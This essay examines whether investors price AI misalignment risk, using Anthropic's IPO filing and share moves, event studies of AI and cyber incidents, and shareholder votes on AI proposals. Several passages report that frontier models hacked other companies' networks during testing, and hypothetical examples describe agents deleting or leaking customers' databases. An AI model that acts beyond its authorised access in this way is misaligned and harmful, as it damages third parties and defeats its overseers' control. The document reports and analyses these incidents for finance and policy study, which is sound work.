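In *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses* (2010), Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg analyzed whole prospectuses, separating wording that resembled other recent prospectuses from wording particular to the company. Companies with more wording of their own tended to have more accurate offer prices, meaning their shares jumped less on the first day of trading. Anthropic's warnings about misalignment are certainly unusual, but the study measured text about every aspect of a business, so it can't show that unusual warnings about one danger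 lead investors to price that danger correctly.

Even an accurate prospectus would describe only part of the harm. Chakravorti objects that Anthropic counts the losses AI could cause its shareholders but leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He keeps a register of 103 AI risks that records who bore the harm, and wants the company to publish a separate statement of risks to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a wider public purpose. But many of these harms are externalities, so disclosing them might not lower the share price.

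### What analysts did with the warnings

Before Anthropic filed its S-1, the research firm PitchBook (2026) scored the company on several qualities that matter to investors. It gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance and expected the filing to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on the scorecard. The new score would depend on whether the founders would control the company through dual-class shares and on the status of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors.

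Governance affects safety indirectly, since whoever controls the company can decide to delay a dangerous model, but a governance score doesn't measure alignment. Mowshowitz argues that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. PitchBook uses "priced risk" for a different danger, the lack of a credible plan for using several vendors after 2029. It expected this to lower the share price unless Anthropic addressed it in the S-1.

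The PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes sees rogue models as an operational risk. In the interview with Morningstar, he advised investors to check the S-1 for serious safety incidents, the company's testing and monitoring, and signs that stronger safeguards might slow releases or limit what it earns from its best models. The filing covered most of those subjects when it appeared a few weeks later. Rolfes did not estimate how much they should affect the price.

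Rolfes was much more precise about Anthropic's valuation. He calculated that $2 trillion would be about 31 times the company's annualised revenue in July, and said its profit margin would have to rise from an estimated 44 percent to 70 percent to justify that price. With the same revenue, that increase in margin would raise profit by 59 percent.

Investors can't use the published probabilities of disaster to estimate how often a model will break into a customer's network or how much business Anthropic would then lose. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan, and Hubinger puts it above 10 percent within a decade. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) treated the question as one for lawyers and drafted some mock risk factors.

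An analyst could put such a figure into an ordinary valuation. Suppose a developer will generate C dollars of cash next year, its cash flow grows at rate g, and investors require a return of r. Each year there is a probability p that a model failure permanently removes a fraction L of its cash flow. The company is then worth about

V = C / (r − g + pL).

With C at $80 billion, r at 10 percent and g at 6 percent, the company is worth $2 trillion if analysts ignore model failures. A 2 percent annual chance of losing 30 percent of its cash flow reduces that value by 13 percent, to about $1.74 trillion. A 10 percent annual chance reduces it by 43 percent, to about $1.14 trillion.

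Whether investors assume a 2 percent or a 10 percent risk of a serious failure changes the valuation by about $600 billion, and Anthropic's S-1 gives them no firm basis for choosing. Analysts can check a forecast of revenue or margins against the company's accounts every quarter, but several years could pass without a serious failure at either level of risk. That may be why analysts list rogue models among the risks and then base their valuations on figures they can check.

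## How share prices react to AI failures and safety decisions

Analysts may leave misalignment out of their valuations, but a share price also reflects the views of thousands of investors who never publish their calculations. If those investors learn that misalignment will cost a developer more than they thought, its share price should fall quickly. Economists check for such reactions with an event study, a statistical test of whether a share had an abnormal return when news came out. The abnormal return is the part of the price change that the general movement of the market doesn't explain.

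Published event studies suggest that AI failures can lower share prices, but none appears to isolate the effect of misalignment. For frontier developers, the evidence consists of a few well-known incidents and about two weeks of trading in Anthropic's shares.

### How an event study works

Researchers first estimate how the share normally moves with the market. They take daily returns for a period before the event, often about a year, and fit a line to them:

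R = α + β × M + noise,

where R is the share's return on a given day, M is the market's return, β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average return when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return on the day of the event is the actual return minus the one the line predicts.

Suppose a developer's shares have a β of 1.2 and an α close to zero. On the day one of its agents wipes a customer's database, the shares fall 3 percent and the market falls 1 percent. The line predicts a fall of 1.2 percent, so the abnormal return is −1.8 percent.

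News can leak early or take time to spread, so researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, such as the day before the event to the day after. They then compare this total, the cumulative abnormal return or CAR, with the share's ordinary noise:

t = CAR / (σ × √n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the daily abnormal returns before the event and n is the number of days in the total. By convention, the result is statistically significant if t is above about 2 or below about −2, which would happen by chance roughly one time in 20. If σ is 1.5 percent, the developer's one-day return of −1.8 percent gives a t of −1.2. The share would move at least that much on nearly a quarter of ordinary days, so the deleted database may have had nothing to do with it.

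An event study measures only the part of the news that surprised investors. Suppose a model failure costs a developer $50 billion, but investors had already thought it 60 percent likely. The share price would already reflect $30 billion of the loss, so the company's value would fall by only $20 billion when the failure happened. A failure that costs the company little can still cause a large fall in its share price if it convinces investors that more expensive ones will follow.

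### Losses too small to see

With daily noise of 1.5 percent, a share has to move about 3 percent in a day before a single event stands out. For a company worth $4 trillion, that is $120 billion. An incident that created an expected liability of $10 billion should lower the share price by 0.25 percent, but the share moves more than that on almost nine ordinary days in ten. Using a three-day total raises the threshold to about 5 percent, or $200 billion, because the noise accumulates.

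An event study of one incident at a company the size of Alphabet can't show whether investors priced a $10 billion liability correctly or ignored it. The test works better for smaller companies because the same loss is a larger fraction of their value, although their share prices usually fluctuate more.

Researchers can reduce the noise by averaging many events. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average fall of 0.25 percent in a day, they would need

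N = (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.25)² ≈ 280

unrelated events. The 2.8 combines the usual threshold for significance with the 80 percent chance of success. Listed frontier developers have had only a handful of widely reported misalignment incidents, so nobody can run this test yet.

### Studies of AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), the largest study specifically about AI failures, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. Smaller companies lost more in percentage terms, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Failures of accuracy hurt share prices most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

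This ranking would make sense if investors care mainly about lost sales. An inaccurate product disappoints paying customers, while some of the harm from an unsafe or unfair product falls on other people. But the categories don't neatly separate misalignment from other faults. A model that gives false answers would probably count as an accuracy failure whether it had learned to please its users or lacked the right information.

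*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found a much larger effect in a much smaller sample. The five US financial companies it examined lost an average of 21.04 percent in the short term after AI incidents, while the rest of the financial industry lost 0.13 percent over three days.

The 21 percent figure is hard to believe as an estimate of what an AI incident usually costs. For a bank worth $100 billion, it would mean a loss of $21 billion. The figure is also an average of only five companies, so one collapse can determine it. If four companies lost 5 percent each and the fifth lost 85 percent, the average would be 21 percent. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than other companies. Some may have been in trouble already, in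 which case their shares might have fallen sharply without any AI incident. The 0.13 percent loss for the industry is so small that ordinary market movements could easily produce it.

No published event study appears to cover the break-ins of summer 2026.

### What happened to the cyber results

Researchers have studied cyber incidents for much longer, and their experience is a warning for anyone studying AI. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, began with 106,248 news headlines and narrowed them to incidents at 119 listed North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Share prices fell by an average of 0.89 percent over three days. This result was highly significant by the usual test, and it implied a total loss of $277 billion in market value.

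The usual test relies on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that a share's price varies as much during the event as before it, but prices tend to swing more when important news comes out. The second is that the events are unrelated. Companies that suffer cyber incidents tend to be similar, so their shares tend to move together, and one incident can affect the whole market.

A small correlation between events can make a big difference. If each pair of events has a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average over N events is

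σ × √((1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N).

Suppose there are 120 events and the noise in three-day returns has a standard deviation of 2.6 percent. If the events are unrelated, the standard error of the average return is 0.24 percent, so an average fall of 0.89 percent gives a t-statistic of −3.7. If returns across events have a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error rises to 0.63 percent and the t-statistic shrinks to −1.4, which is no longer significant.

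When the researchers corrected for both problems, the average effect was still −0.89 percent, but it too could have been chance. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a later version of the study by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, concludes that investors price cyber risk selectively. Data breaches cost companies an average of 1.3 percent of their value, or $1.9 billion, and health companies lost 5.2 percent. Ransomware had no clear effect.

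AI failures probably cluster even more than cyber incidents do, because many involve technology companies in the same few years. The 120 failures that Song and colleagues examined may therefore provide less evidence than 120 independent failures would.

The results for data breaches suggest that misalignment incidents would be most likely to affect a developer's share price if they harmed its customers. A breach exposes customers' information, and those customers can leave. An agent that leaks a client's records or deletes the client's database would cause a similar problem for its developer. An agent that breaks into the network of an organisation that isn't a customer might not, even if its behaviour were more alarming.

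Another way to test whether investors price a risk is to compare companies rather than dates. If investors recognise that some companies are more exposed to the risk, they should pay less for those companies' shares relative to expected profits, and therefore earn higher returns on average when nothing goes wrong. Maréchal and colleagues cite four studies that found some evidence of this for cyber risk. This approach could detect a risk that investors had priced long before any incident, but it requires many companies with different levels of exposure. Too few frontier developers are listed to try it with misalignment.

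### Google's and Meta's chatbots

The best-known share price falls after AI failures happened at Google's parent, Alphabet. The table shows them alongside a scandal at Meta.

| Incident | Trading day | Company's shares | Nasdaq index | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard makes a factual error in an advertisement | 8 February 2023 | Down 7.7% | Down 1.7% | Microsoft had launched an AI version of its Bing search engine the day before |
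| Google's Gemini produces historically false images | 26 February 2024 | Down 4.4% | Down 0.1% | Google had suspended images of people four days earlier |
| Reuters reveals Meta's chatbot rules for children | 14 August 2025 | Little changed | Little changed | A US senator announced an inquiry the next day |

Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in one day after the Bard advertisement, in which the chatbot said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. Even if Alphabet's daily noise was 2 percent, an abnormal return of about −6 percent is far too large to be a normal fluctuation.

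But Google's share price probably fell because of competition. The mistake about the telescope was an ordinary error, and investors were unlikely to think it would cost Google $100 billion. They had just seen Microsoft use OpenAI's technology to compete with Google's search engine, and Google's AI event in Paris disappointed many of them on the day the shares fell. The mistake gave them a reason to think that Google was behind. Microsoft's shares fell only 0.3 percent on a bad day for technology companies, which fits this explanation.

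The Gemini failure comes closer to misalignment, because Google trained the model towards an imperfect stand-in for what it wanted and got behaviour nobody intended. In February 2024 the model drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian people, among other historical mistakes. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases where a range was clearly wrong.

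Google suspended the feature on a Thursday, but Alphabet's shares didn't fall sharply until the following Monday, when they lost about $80 billion in value. Over the weekend, critics had argued that the images revealed poor management and a weak AI strategy. The fall may reflect those concerns more than the cost of a faulty image generator.

The delay also illustrates the risk of searching several days for a reaction. If a researcher checks five ordinary days after an incident and picks the worst, the chance that it will look significant is 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single day. Alphabet's fall was large enough to remain significant after correcting for this, but many smaller ones would not.

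In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passage. Its shares barely moved on the day of the report, then fell about 2 percent the following Monday, when the Texas attorney general announced an investigation. That fall reduced Meta's market value by more than $40 billion, but it was within the normal range for one day.

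The scandal is also weak evidence about misalignment, because Meta's staff had written and approved the rules, and a chatbot that followed them was doing what the company had allowed. If investors had reacted strongly, they would have been responding to Meta's judgement and the likelihood of new regulation.

### The break-ins of 2026

The break-ins that developers disclosed in summer 2026 should have been a clearer test of how share prices react to misalignment, because they were much closer to it than a chatbot's factual error is. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

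Yet both companies are so large that a sensible share-price reaction would probably be too small to notice, even if investors expected the break-ins to cost Alphabet $10 billion in damages, security spending and lost customers. Investors had already heard about similar break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in July, so they may have expected more. If Alphabet's shares barely moved, investors may have been indifferent, made a small and accurate correction, or priced in the problem weeks before.

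Anthropic depended more on the behaviour of its models than either company did, but its shares were not yet publicly traded when it disclosed the break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. Private investors agree on a new price only when the company raises money or someone sells a stake, so there was no daily price to examine.

The share prices of Anthropic's listed shareholders are a poor measure of how investors react to its failures, because a large fall in Anthropic's value could be a small loss for them. Suppose a company worth $2.5 trillion owned a tenth of Anthropic, and the break-ins reduced Anthropic's $965 billion valuation by 10 percent. The shareholder would lose less than $10 billion, about 0.4 percent of its own value.

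CrowdStrike's share price reacted visibly to the outage of July 2024. The shares fell 11 percent on the day of the outage and 13 percent on the next trading day, reducing the company's market value by about $19 billion. The wider market fell less than 1 percent on the first day. The loss in market value was more than ten times the highest estimate of the insured losses, presumably because investors feared that customers would leave.

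CrowdStrike was much smaller than Alphabet, sold mainly one kind of product, and had harmed its own customers. Anthropic also sells mainly one kind of product, so a serious Claude failure at thousands of businesses could have a similar effect. The break-ins harmed few organisations, and most of Anthropic's customers had no direct reason to leave.

### Anthropic's offering price

Anthropic's shares have had a daily market price since it listed them in November 2026. Investors had read its warnings about catastrophic and existential risks and still paid more than its bankers had proposed. The bankers' range was $70 to $78 a share, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), but on 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83 and offered 980 million shares.

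A price above the range means that investors ordered more shares than the bankers had expected. It does not show that investors dismissed the warnings, because bankers usually propose a range after the prospectus is public and would have allowed for whatever effect they expected the warnings to have. Nobody can observe what investors would have paid without the warnings, which might have been $84 or $100.

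Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the offering price, even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The gain was not unusual, since new US listings have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day since 1980.

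The shares then moved violently in both directions.

| Date | Anthropic's shares | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Closed just above $97 | First day of trading |
| 20 November | Fell | Nvidia lost 14% as technology shares slumped |
| 24 November | Fell 6.5% to $81.91 | No clear cause |
| 27 November | Rose 11.0% to about $92 | Nasdaq rose 2.3% |
| 30 November | Rose 15.9% to $106.45 | Training delay, encryption rumours and revenue rumours |
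| 3 December | Rose above $123 during the day, a record | Technology companies and US agencies discussed new encryption findings |

The falls in Anthropic's share price in November seem to have had little to do with safety. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) describes the fall on 20 November as part of a wider slump in technology shares. Four days later the price dropped below the $83 IPO price, and *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026) found no immediate explanation. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this second fall to doubts about high AI valuations, and notes that Anthropic had missed a rally in other AI shares the day before.

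The small number of shares available may have made these swings larger. Anthropic eventually sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the roughly 13 billion implied by its market value. Many existing shareholders can't sell for 180 days. When few shares are available to borrow, people who think a company is overvalued have trouble betting against it, so the price can mostly reflect optimists' views. However, people pessimistic about Anthropic's safety could still bet against the shares using options, which were already trading by 24 November.

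### The training delay of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei announced a training delay that he said would improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company's shares closed 15.9 percent higher. Anthropic's market value rose by about $190 billion, even though a delay of six weeks or more could help competitors.

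Investors' reaction matters because executives who own shares, or need to sell them to raise money, have a reason to avoid decisions that investors punish. If investors reward a safety delay, the next one becomes easier to justify. Kim (2026), in an article for the South Korean news site Newsway, interprets the share price rise as a sign that investors now judge AI companies on safety and reliability as well as performance.

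A proper event study of the day is impossible because Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days, which gives just five daily changes for estimating how they normally move with the market. If they moved twice as much as the Nasdaq index, which rose 1.45 percent, the abnormal return would be about 13 percent. But the five changes suggest daily noise of about 7 percent, so even a jump of 14 percent, which would be extraordinary for Alphabet, might not stand out.

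The broad market explains only a small part of the rise, but a rebound in AI shares could explain much more. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) reports that several large AI-related companies recovered earlier losses that day. Anthropic had also gained 11 percent on the previous trading day, before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). In *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, Moadel (2026) compares Anthropic with CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent computing power to AI developers. They gained 23 and 18 percent in the week to 2 December, each more than half of Anthropic's gain.

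Investors may also have thought the delay too short to matter. If a three-month delay would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion in revenue, as in the earlier example, a six-week delay would cost about half as much, or less than 0.1 percent of the company's value. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But shares in AI hardware suppliers rose that day, with Micron up almost 7 percent and Seagate more than 10 percent. Investors who expected a serious slowdown in AI development would probably have sold those shares.

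A trivial delay would explain why Anthropic's shares didn't fall, but not why they rose. The Chinese financial site JRJ (2026), in *Anthropic Jumps Nearly 9%, Back Above $100 a Share*, linked the early gain to rumours of better-than-expected revenue in November. It also cited an analyst who expected the company's annualised revenue to grow about 10 percent that month from $81 billion.

Rumours about encryption were probably more important. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that people in the industry speculated over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to break encryption. On the Monday, Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something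 Earth-Shaking*, considers this the main reason for the rise, though he acknowledges that there were many.

Other companies' share prices support the encryption explanation. Palo Alto Networks rose 10 percent and CrowdStrike rose 8 percent on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). Security companies could expect more business if existing encryption looked weak, but had little to gain from a delay in training Claude. On 3 December, when investors were again discussing encryption, Palo Alto Networks was up nearly 17 percent by midday and Anthropic's shares reached another record.

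Some evidence also counts against this explanation. By 1 December Anthropic had disclosed that its models had found a theoretical shortcut in post-quantum encryption (Betz (2026), in *Anthropic AI tests future encryption limits*). Cloudflare, an internet security company, said that the work did not affect systems in use. If investors had bid up the shares because they expected a more dramatic discovery, the price should have fallen back, but it rose about 4 percent that day. Perhaps investors valued what the work showed Claude could do, whether or not it threatened encryption. If so, they were rewarding a capability that could also make misuse more dangerous.

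The timing of the rise doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The shares were up about 7 percent when the market opened, after Amodei's announcement, and the gain more than doubled by the close. But investors could also have heard the encryption rumours over the weekend, and couldn't trade on them until the market opened.

The size of the rise is a further reason to doubt that investors were mainly paying for safety. The $2 trillion developer in the earlier example would permanently lose 30 percent of its cash flow in a serious model failure. If investors put the annual chance of such a failure at 2 percent, the delay would have to cut it to about 0.2 percent to raise the company's value by 13 percent. If they put it at 10 percent, the delay would have to cut it to 7.3 percent. Six more weeks of safety work might reduce the risk, but investors would have needed extraordinary confidence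 in the results to pay 13 percent more for the company because of them.

Amodei's announcement included other measures besides the delay, and an investor could like any of them without valuing alignment. According to Nolan, Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, and had made its models harder to steal. Better protection against theft would preserve a valuable asset even if it did nothing about misalignment. Amodei also proposed laws that would restrict powerful models whose safety measures had not kept up, and those laws would slow Anthropic's competitors as well.

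The rebound in AI shares and the encryption rumours therefore seem more likely causes than the delay. Although the delay caused no visible loss, it could have reduced the gain without anyone noticing. If investors had cut Anthropic's value by $20 billion because of it, the shares might have risen 15.9 percent instead of 17.6 percent.

January may provide a better test, because Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. If the company announced an extension on a quiet day, other news would be less likely to confuse the result, and researchers would have several more weeks of prices for comparison. But even if the daily noise in Anthropic's share price had fallen to 4 percent by then, the shares would have to move about 8 percent, or about $130 billion at the 3 December price, for the reaction to stand out.

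## Shareholder votes on AI oversight

An investor who dislikes how a company handles AI can sell the shares, or keep them and ask other shareholders to vote for a change. A vote is easier to interpret than a share price because it concerns a specific request. But so far shareholders have voted mostly on AI risks other than misalignment, such as copyright and data centres' power use. At several large developers, the founders can also outvote everyone else.

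### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Before its annual meeting, a listed US company sends shareholders a proxy statement describing each item up for a vote and a proxy card that lets them vote without attending. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a shareholder can have the company include a proposal of up to 500 words. The shareholder must have held at least $25,000 of the company's shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Most proposals ask for a report or a new policy, and they are usually advisory because state law gives the board the power to run the company. Directors can ignore an advisory proposal even if it wins a majority, though some investors may then vote against them at the next election.

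A company may exclude a shareholder proposal on certain grounds, such as that it concerns ordinary business. Companies used to ask SEC staff first whether the staff agreed. In November 2025 the staff stopped reviewing almost all of these requests for the 2026 season, citing a shortage of resources after a government shutdown, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026). Companies still had to give notice of an exclusion. If a company stated that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, the staff replied, without checking the argument, that they would not object (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*).

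The change made little difference overall. Westcott's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026) reports that companies left out 22 percent of proposals in 2026, compared with 24 percent in 2025. It seems to have mattered more at Amazon. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, but SEC staff agreed on only five, and four reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. One of the seven concerned responsible AI, according to Westcott. A coalition of union investors urged shareholders to vote against the directors it blamed, but those directors still received 90 to 94 percent support.

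Shareholders may soon lose Rule 14a-8, the federal rule on shareholder proposals. In August 2026 SEC staff stopped replying to companies' notices that they planned to exclude proposals, and in September the agency proposed to rescind the rule. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's authority and that state law and companies' own documents should decide which proposals shareholders vote on. Opponents were still preparing to lobby Congress on 1 December, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026). Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

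A requirement like the one in Texas law could replace the rule. Texas lets companies require a shareholder who files a proposal to own $1 million of shares or 3 percent of the company, and to seek support from holders of at least 67 percent of the shares. Westcott reports that Dell adopted this requirement in 2026. Many of the religious orders and small funds that file AI proposals might struggle to meet it.

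### The results from 2024 to 2026

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that recommends how investors should vote. Across all US companies, Zepralka and colleagues counted 20 AI proposals in 2026. None won a majority, and median support was about 10 percent.

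The table shows the 2026 results at the three companies, drawn from Glass Lewis and Westcott.

| Subject of the proposal | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI and data centres on climate goals | 7.4% | 18.4% | 6.9% |
| Sourcing of training data | 12.3% | No vote | 10.2% |
| AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | No vote | No vote |
| Data privacy and surveillance | 6.0% | No vote | No vote |
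| Board oversight of AI | 3.7% | No vote | No vote |
| Water use by data centres | 1.5% | No vote | No vote |
| AI council made up mainly of workers | No vote | 0.001% | No vote |

These ten results average 7.6 percent, so they are probably the ones behind Glass Lewis' figure. Investors' views seem to have changed less in 2026 than the average implies. Support for the data-sourcing proposal barely moved, from 12.4 to 12.3 percent at Alphabet and from 9.9 to 10.2 percent at Meta. Support for Amazon's climate proposal fell from 20.1 to 18.4 percent. Much of the fall in the average came from unpopular new proposals. Without the water and workers' council proposals, the 2026 average would have been 9.3 percent, close to the 2025 figure.

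The result at Amazon was only 0.001 percent because the council proposal was not on the proxy ballot. United for Respect (2026), a workers' group, wrote it as a floor resolution, which a shareholder raises at the meeting itself. Amazon's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists only four shareholder proposals, and Barchart's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS Growth* (2026) describes the council as a separate proposal from the floor. Most investors vote by proxy before the meeting, so they could not mark a vote for it, and the company's representatives could generally vote their shares against it. If holders of 8 billion shares took part, 0.001 percent would be 80,000 shares. Glass Lewis cites the result as a sign that investors are reluctant to override boards on AI, but almost none of them had a real chance to support the council.

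Some proposals at other technology companies have done better. In 2024, 37.5 percent of votes at Apple supported a request from the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. Apple's shareholders rejected a proposal about AI training data in 2025. At Microsoft's 2025 meeting, more than 26 percent supported a report on whether the company does enough to stop customers using its technology to abuse human rights. That proposal is due for another vote on 8 December 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The same document reports that 56 percent of investors other than insiders voted for a similar proposal at the software company Palantir.

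### How many proposals concerned model behaviour

None of the ten proposals in the table appears to be specifically about misalignment. The Microsoft and Palantir proposals concern misuse by customers. The data-sourcing proposals concern the data that goes into a model, and the climate and water proposals concern data centers. The workers' council would have reviewed systems including those used in hiring, discipline and dismissal. In June, Walmart's investors also rejected a request to report on AI's effect on workers, according to Reuters' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report* (2026).

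Two of the shareholder proposals at Alphabet could cover misalignment. One addressed misinformation, which a model can also produce through ordinary error or misuse. The other, on board oversight, was broader. It would have made the audit committee responsible for AI risks "that may impact the human rights of users and other stakeholders", according to *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, published by the investor network PRI. That wording clearly covers a chatbot that harms its users, but it might not cover an agent that breaks into another company's network during a test.

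The three companies held their meetings in May and June, before developers disclosed the break-ins of summer 2026, so the votes don't reflect investors' reactions to them. Shareholders at all three will have their first chance to respond by vote at the 2027 meetings, if the companies allow such proposals onto the ballot. One proposal already filed for Amazon's 2027 meeting concerns investment risk. SOC Investment Group (2026) wants the company to report the returns on its spending on data centres, AI models and AI labs, and cites negative free cash flow of $42 billion over twelve months.

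### Removing the founders' votes

The reported percentages understate support among ordinary investors at Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its unlisted Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. The founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of the Class B shares. According to Glass Lewis, they hold 52.9 percent of the votes for the 2026 meeting, so no proposal they oppose can pass.

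To estimate what everyone else thought, subtract the founders' votes from the total:

support among other shareholders = F / (V − B),

where F is the number of votes for the proposal, V is the number of votes for and against, and B is the number of founders' votes, assuming they all voted against. If every share had voted, the data-sourcing proposal's 12.3 percent would mean that 12.3 / (100 − 52.9), or 26 percent, of the remaining votes supported it.

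But shareholders didn't cast every available vote, and most of the uncast votes belonged to outside investors. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), citing the company's SEC filing, reports 1.51 billion votes for the data proposal and 10.81 billion against, out of a possible 14.18 billion. The founders held about 7.5 billion of the possible votes. If the founders cast all of theirs against the proposal, other shareholders cast about 4.8 billion votes, 31 percent of them in favour.

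The article assumes that other insiders who own Class B shares also voted with the board. The table applies both assumptions to Alphabet's main proposals.

| Alphabet proposal | Reported support | Without the founders' votes | Without any Class B votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 31% | 79% | 96% |
| Sourcing of training data | 12% | 31% | 38% |
| AI-generated misinformation | 9% | 24% | 29% |
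| Climate goals and data centres | 7% | 19% | 23% |
| Board oversight of AI | 4% | 10% | 12% |

These estimates would be too high if some founders or other insiders abstained or supported a proposal. Even on these estimates, none of the AI proposals won a majority among outside investors, so they would have failed without the dual-class structure, though by smaller margins.

With the same adjustment, ordinary investors at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta seem to have held similar views on the climate proposals, although reported support at Amazon was more than twice as high. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls 60.8 percent of its votes, so the 6.9 percent result there represents about 18 percent of the other votes, or more if some other shareholders didn't vote. The equivalent figure at Alphabet is about 19 percent. Amazon, which has a single class of voting shares, reported 18.4 percent.

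Founders' votes can also keep a proposal off the next ballot. Under Rule 14a-8, a company can exclude a proposal that shareholders have recently voted on twice if it received less than 15 percent the second time. If the founders oppose an Alphabet proposal, it needs about 38 percent of other shareholders' votes to reach 15 percent overall. The data proposal received less than that, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that it will still be eligible in 2027.

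### Why most investors vote no

The steepest fall in support, between 2024 and 2025, coincided with a wider turn against social and environmental proposals. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest proxy adviser, recommended voting for 43 percent of them in 2024 but only 10 percent in 2025 and 13 percent in 2026, according to Westcott. Political pressure may have contributed. In February 2025 SEC staff reinterpreted the ownership rules, which made large investors more cautious about pressing companies for changes. In December President Trump ordered the agency to review its rules on proxy advisers. A general retreat explains the timing better than a sudden loss of concern about AI, since far more companies began listing AI as a risk during this period.

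The largest asset managers were already voting against most social and environmental proposals. BlackRock supported about 4 percent of them in the year to June 2024 and less than 2 percent the following year. It said many were too prescriptive, lacked economic merit or dealt with risks that companies were already managing. Vanguard supported none of about 400 at US companies in the 2024 season. These figures cover all social and environmental subjects, so they reflect a general policy more than a judgement about AI.

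Other managers have stated specific expectations about AI and sometimes voted accordingly. In 2023 Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, said boards should be accountable for AI and companies should manage its risks and explain how they use it. Britain's Legal & General has asked for similar commitments. Both supported the 2024 proposal at Apple. PRI's *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices* lists three smaller European managers that planned to support a proposal at Alphabet for an assessment of AI in advertising. One of them, Anima, said the assessment would help shareholders understand how the company oversees the risks. The Alphabet proposal received 14.3 percent of the vote.

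Proxy advisers' recommendations may help explain why some AI proposals did better than others. Westcott reports that ISS supported the data-sourcing proposals at Alphabet and Meta but opposed proposals at Alphabet on misinformation, privacy and board oversight. Alphabet's data-sourcing proposal received more votes than any of the other three, even though it came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, and such groups usually get very little support. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that proposals from groups opposed to environmental and social activism averaged 24 percent support when ISS backed them and 3 percent when it didn't. For social proposals, the averages were 34 and 10 percent.

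This doesn't prove that investors simply follow ISS, because ISS may back proposals that investors would have supported anyway. ISS opposed both the misinformation proposal and the one on board oversight, so its advice also can't explain why the first got more than twice as many votes.

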